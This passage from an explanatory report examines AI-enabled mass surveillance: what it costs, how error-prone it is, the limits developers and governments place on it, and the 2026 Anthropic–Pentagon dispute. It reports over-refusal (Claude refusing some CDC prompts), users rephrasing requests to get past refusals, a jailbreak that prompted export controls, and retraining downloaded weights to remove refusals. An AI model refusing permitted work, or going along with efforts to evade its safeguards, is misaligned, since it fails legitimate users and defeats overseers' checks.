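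Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still needed people to make cultural and political judgements.

Democracies are adopting these tools in their justice systems too. Brazilian courts have reportedly developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs, some based on language models, for tasks such as finding precedents and drafting documents. In the United States, civil-rights advocates worry that AI systems for analysing evidence could overlook material that helps the defendant. Defence lawyers there have some chance of challenging the results, but researchers found that prosecutors in Shanghai told defendants what an iFlyTek system had recommended without telling them how it worked or how accurate it was.

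### The price of reading everyone's messages

The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months.

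Suppose a government already holds the messages of 10 million people, each of whom writes 50 a day. Assume that a model can check one person's messages for a day at the cost of one exam question:

yearly cost = number of people × cost per person per day × 365

| | At January 2025 prices | At mid-2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person per day | $0.30 | $0.0004 |
| Cost per day for 10 million people | $3 million | $4,000 |
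| Cost per year | $1.1 billion | $1.5 million |

If a human reader needed four minutes for each person's messages, the same job would take about 83,000 readers working eight hours every day.

The exam question is only a rough substitute for a day's messages, which are longer but take less reasoning. An agency that runs an open-weight model also has to buy and power its own computers. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact. They also find that the decline in price for a given level of performance slows over time, to about fivefold a year after two years. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the total would be $15 million a year, about an eighth of what Uganda paid for its cameras.

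The estimate covers reading the messages, not collecting them. A state can collect public posts, and it can order a local messaging company to hand over whatever the company can read. To get encrypted messages that the company can't read, the state still needs spyware, which is expensive. Cheap reading makes encryption more valuable, because unencrypted messages used to be fairly safe when nobody had time to read them.

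### Errors multiply too

The more people the model checks, the more mistakes it makes, as with face searches. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million people are planning a protest. Each day the model flags 900 of them, along with one in every 1,000 of the others.

The police would get about 10,900 names a day, of which only 8 per cent would be right. If each name took half an hour to check, the force would need about 680 officers just for the checks. If the errors were random, about three people in ten would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the model would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as those who joke about politics or write in a dialect it handles poorly.

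A second, better model could check the flagged messages first. Even at 30 cents a message, this would cost only about $3,300 a day. It would catch many simple misreadings but help less with sarcasm or missing context, because it would read the same words. Wen and Li's high-confidence filter has a similar limit, since 3 to 11 per cent of the names that passed it were wrong.

The harm then depends on what the police do with a name. Arrests take officers' time, so police have some reason to check their list first, although police in Xinjiang were ordered not to question theirs. Automatic warnings, such as Iran's traffic-camera messages, take almost no work to send, and the police can leave the recipient to dispute them.

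Mistaken identifications are especially hard to correct across a border. If the Hacker News results held for 100,000 anonymous critics living abroad, a government could identify about 67,000 of them for $100,000 to $400,000. It would also attach the wrong name to about 7,400 accounts. Some of the people wrongly named might have relatives at home, and the police could question those relatives about posts that nobody in the family wrote.

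## Limits that AI developers and governments place on model use

A government that wants to use a model for surveillance can rent access from the developer, or download a model and run it on its own machines. If it rents, it has to get past several controls, some of which apply before the model answers any questions.

### From sign-up to account ban

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their models only in listed countries, and in 2025 neither list included China. That September, Anthropic also stopped selling to any company in which firms from an excluded country hold more than half the shares, so a Chinese firm can't sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Individuals can evade these rules more easily than companies can. OpenAI thought the user who wanted plans for a social media "probe" might have connected from China through a VPN, which makes internet traffic seem to come from somewhere else.

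Since 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers for government-issued ID before giving them its most capable models. When Anthropic released two related models in June 2026, it limited Mythos 5 to companies it had already vetted and offered Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to everyone (Masnick, 2026, Techdirt). An ID check shows who signed up but not whom they work for, so an employee of a police contractor could pass it.

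The customer also accepts a usage policy. The table compares three general policies from 2024 and 2025 with the terms Anthropic gave the US military, as described in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

| Policy | Surveillance it rules out | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Face databases built without consent, live face identification by police in public places, unauthorised profiling | Anyone |
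| Google, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Anyone |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Tracking a person's location, emotions or communications without consent | Anyone |
| Anthropic's military terms, January 2026 | "mass surveillance of Americans" | Americans |

Taken literally, rules that require people's consent to surveillance would prohibit almost all police surveillance, because suspects don't consent. But a developer can agree to different terms with a government, and the public may never see them.

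Developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Fable 5 can instead hand a suspicious request to a less capable model. Refusals sometimes obstruct harmless work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A determined user can often rephrase a request or ask for something less obviously harmful, as the user behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi did.

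A developer that monitors many requests from the same account can catch misuse it would miss when deciding whether to refuse a single request. It can then close the account, as OpenAI did in its surveillance cases, but the user keeps the answers already received and can move to another model. Some hosts have also limited what they may inspect, as Microsoft had in the Unit 8200 case.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

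American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

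The dispute sharpened after 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, about its technology's role in the capture. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that such questions made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

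On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

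### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | That "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a system | That "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
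| Early ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Left the designation in place in April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin's March injunction also suspended Trump's order to the agencies. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reports that the government appealed within about a week. In Washington, the judges refused to suspend the other designation after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology in wartime. MeriTalk reported that this refusal kept contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

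Lin ruled in August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without giving it a proper chance to respond. She saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Her order requires the government to withdraw the directives that blacklisted the company, according to TechSpot.

Administration officials then made conflicting statements about Anthropic. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Michael wrote that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael was at least partly right, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

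The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract, since it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being named a national security threat.

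On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the Pentagon's business, since Emil Michael ruled out its return in October, according to Stan (2026) (*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

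### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The Pentagon argues that voters and courts already hold it accountable, since voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful operation, while Anthropic is unelected. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also says it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, so its objection is to a supplier holding a veto. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception, which a commander under attack could hardly wait for.

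Government lawyers added that the Pentagon can't inspect a model as it would hardware, because models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Katsas took the worry seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

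American agencies say they can lawfully buy phone-location histories without a warrant. A clause permitting all lawful uses would presumably let them have a model combine those histories with other purchased records, for millions of people at once. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law didn't anticipate. Until Congress closes this gap, a contract may be the only restriction, though Michael could answer that Congress should close such gaps.

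The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. The argument is a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. In Techdirt's collected articles on Anthropic, Beadon, Moody and colleagues quote Altman telling OpenAI employees that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." His statement is compatible with a contract that bans a few kinds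 of use but gives the company no say over individual operations.

### People outside the United States

Anthropic refuses to assist mass surveillance of Americans, but this doesn't protect, for example, an Egyptian exile in Berlin. It also refuses to assist lethal autonomous warfare against people of any nationality, but that limit concerns weapons rather than surveillance. Anthropic's general usage policy would protect the exile, but its military terms replaced that policy with a looser one. By January 2026 those terms expressly permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

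Foreigners therefore have to rely on US surveillance law, which protects them much less than it protects Americans. The prohibition Altman described also covers only domestic surveillance. Anthropic could fairly defend targeted collection abroad by arguing that foreign intelligence is a legitimate job for any state, and that a contract forbidding it would be useless to an intelligence agency. But these arguments don't justify mass surveillance of people just because they live in another country.

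### What each kind of deployment allows

Developers can enforce their terms only where they can see or control the model's use.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Requests and answers, within its privacy terms | Block requests, change the model, close the account |
| Inside a closed government network | Only what the customer chooses to report | Invoke the contract, withhold the next version |
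| On a customer's machines, from downloaded weights | Nothing | Nothing technical |

Anthropic gave the court sworn evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government didn't rebut this. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts. The military version, Claude Gov, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. In its order, the court described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

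This evidence helped Anthropic in San Francisco, because a company with no access to a running system can't sabotage it. Without access, Anthropic also has no technical way of knowing whether the Pentagon honours the ban on mass surveillance. It would have to learn of a breach from a contractor, a whistleblower or the press.

Anthropic still has some influence over later versions. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The two courts' findings are compatible, since Anthropic can't change the installed copy but could train the next one to refuse more or decline to supply it. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and could keep the old one if it disliked the changes.

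A downloaded model includes the refusals its developer trained into it, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. A licence does little to prevent prohibited uses, because the developer can call a use unauthorised but can't switch off a downloaded model. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

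### How long a refusal withholds a capability

A customer refused by the leading developers could wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A perfectly coordinated refusal would therefore delay the customer's access to the newest general abilities by about three months, or six if Chinese developers also stopped releasing weights.

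Raschka's estimate uses overall benchmark scores, and open-weight models can lag further in particular skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. However, open-weight models can already do many surveillance tasks. They were among the best in Wen and Li's test of identifying anonymous people, and an agency doesn't need the newest model to sort messages or summarise reports.

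An agency that is refused service also has to run the model itself, which is easier for a large police force than for a small contractor. But either may be able to rent an open-weight model from a cloud company that vets its customers less strictly.

### Government controls on models and chips

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited social scoring, the indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bars police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people and responding to terrorist threats. These rules would probably make risk scores like Xinjiang's illegal in the EU.

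The AI Act's bans apply to systems sold or used in the EU, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. A European company that sells a scoring program to a foreign police force for use abroad is therefore subject to export law, including the catch-all clause, but not to the bans. The bans may apply if the company runs the program in Europe for the customer, because the Act also covers organisations that use AI systems from within the EU.

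China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not providing access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign police command centre, but not to let the same police use it over the internet. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so it wouldn't affect models like DeepSeek-R1. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but nothing reported about the draft suggests that officials would refuse a sale because a foreign government planned to monitor its own citizens.

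The United States has concentrated on restricting chip exports. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, though in January 2026 it began reviewing applications for some of them, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. These controls hinder companies that develop models more than police forces that use them, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

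American controls on the models themselves have been less settled. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted openly published models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

In June 2026, however, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a few days after their release. Masnick reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had told the government about. Anthropic shut off access, and an agreement with the administration later that month let it release the models again. Because the models were hosted, the controls worked faster than any export control on cameras or spyware. The government acted over security, not surveillance, but it could use the same power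 against a foreign police customer or to pressure a developer. In October, Michael argued that export controls could keep AI labs in line.

### The case for open weights

The June shutdown is also an argument for open weights, because nobody can withdraw a model from a hospital that runs its own copy. Customers who had built their work on Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision in Washington. Open weights also let researchers examine a model directly, and let speakers of neglected languages adapt it without waiting for a company to decide that doing so would be profitable. They can also protect people from surveillance, since a journalist who translates leaked documents on her own laptop doesn't have to send them to a company that a court could order to hand them over.

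Police gain the same independence when they download a model, and developers can't reserve that benefit for journalists. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks. Chinese police bureaus' announcements about DeepSeek have since made concerns about misuse more concrete, but restricting future releases wouldn't remove the copies the bureaus already have.
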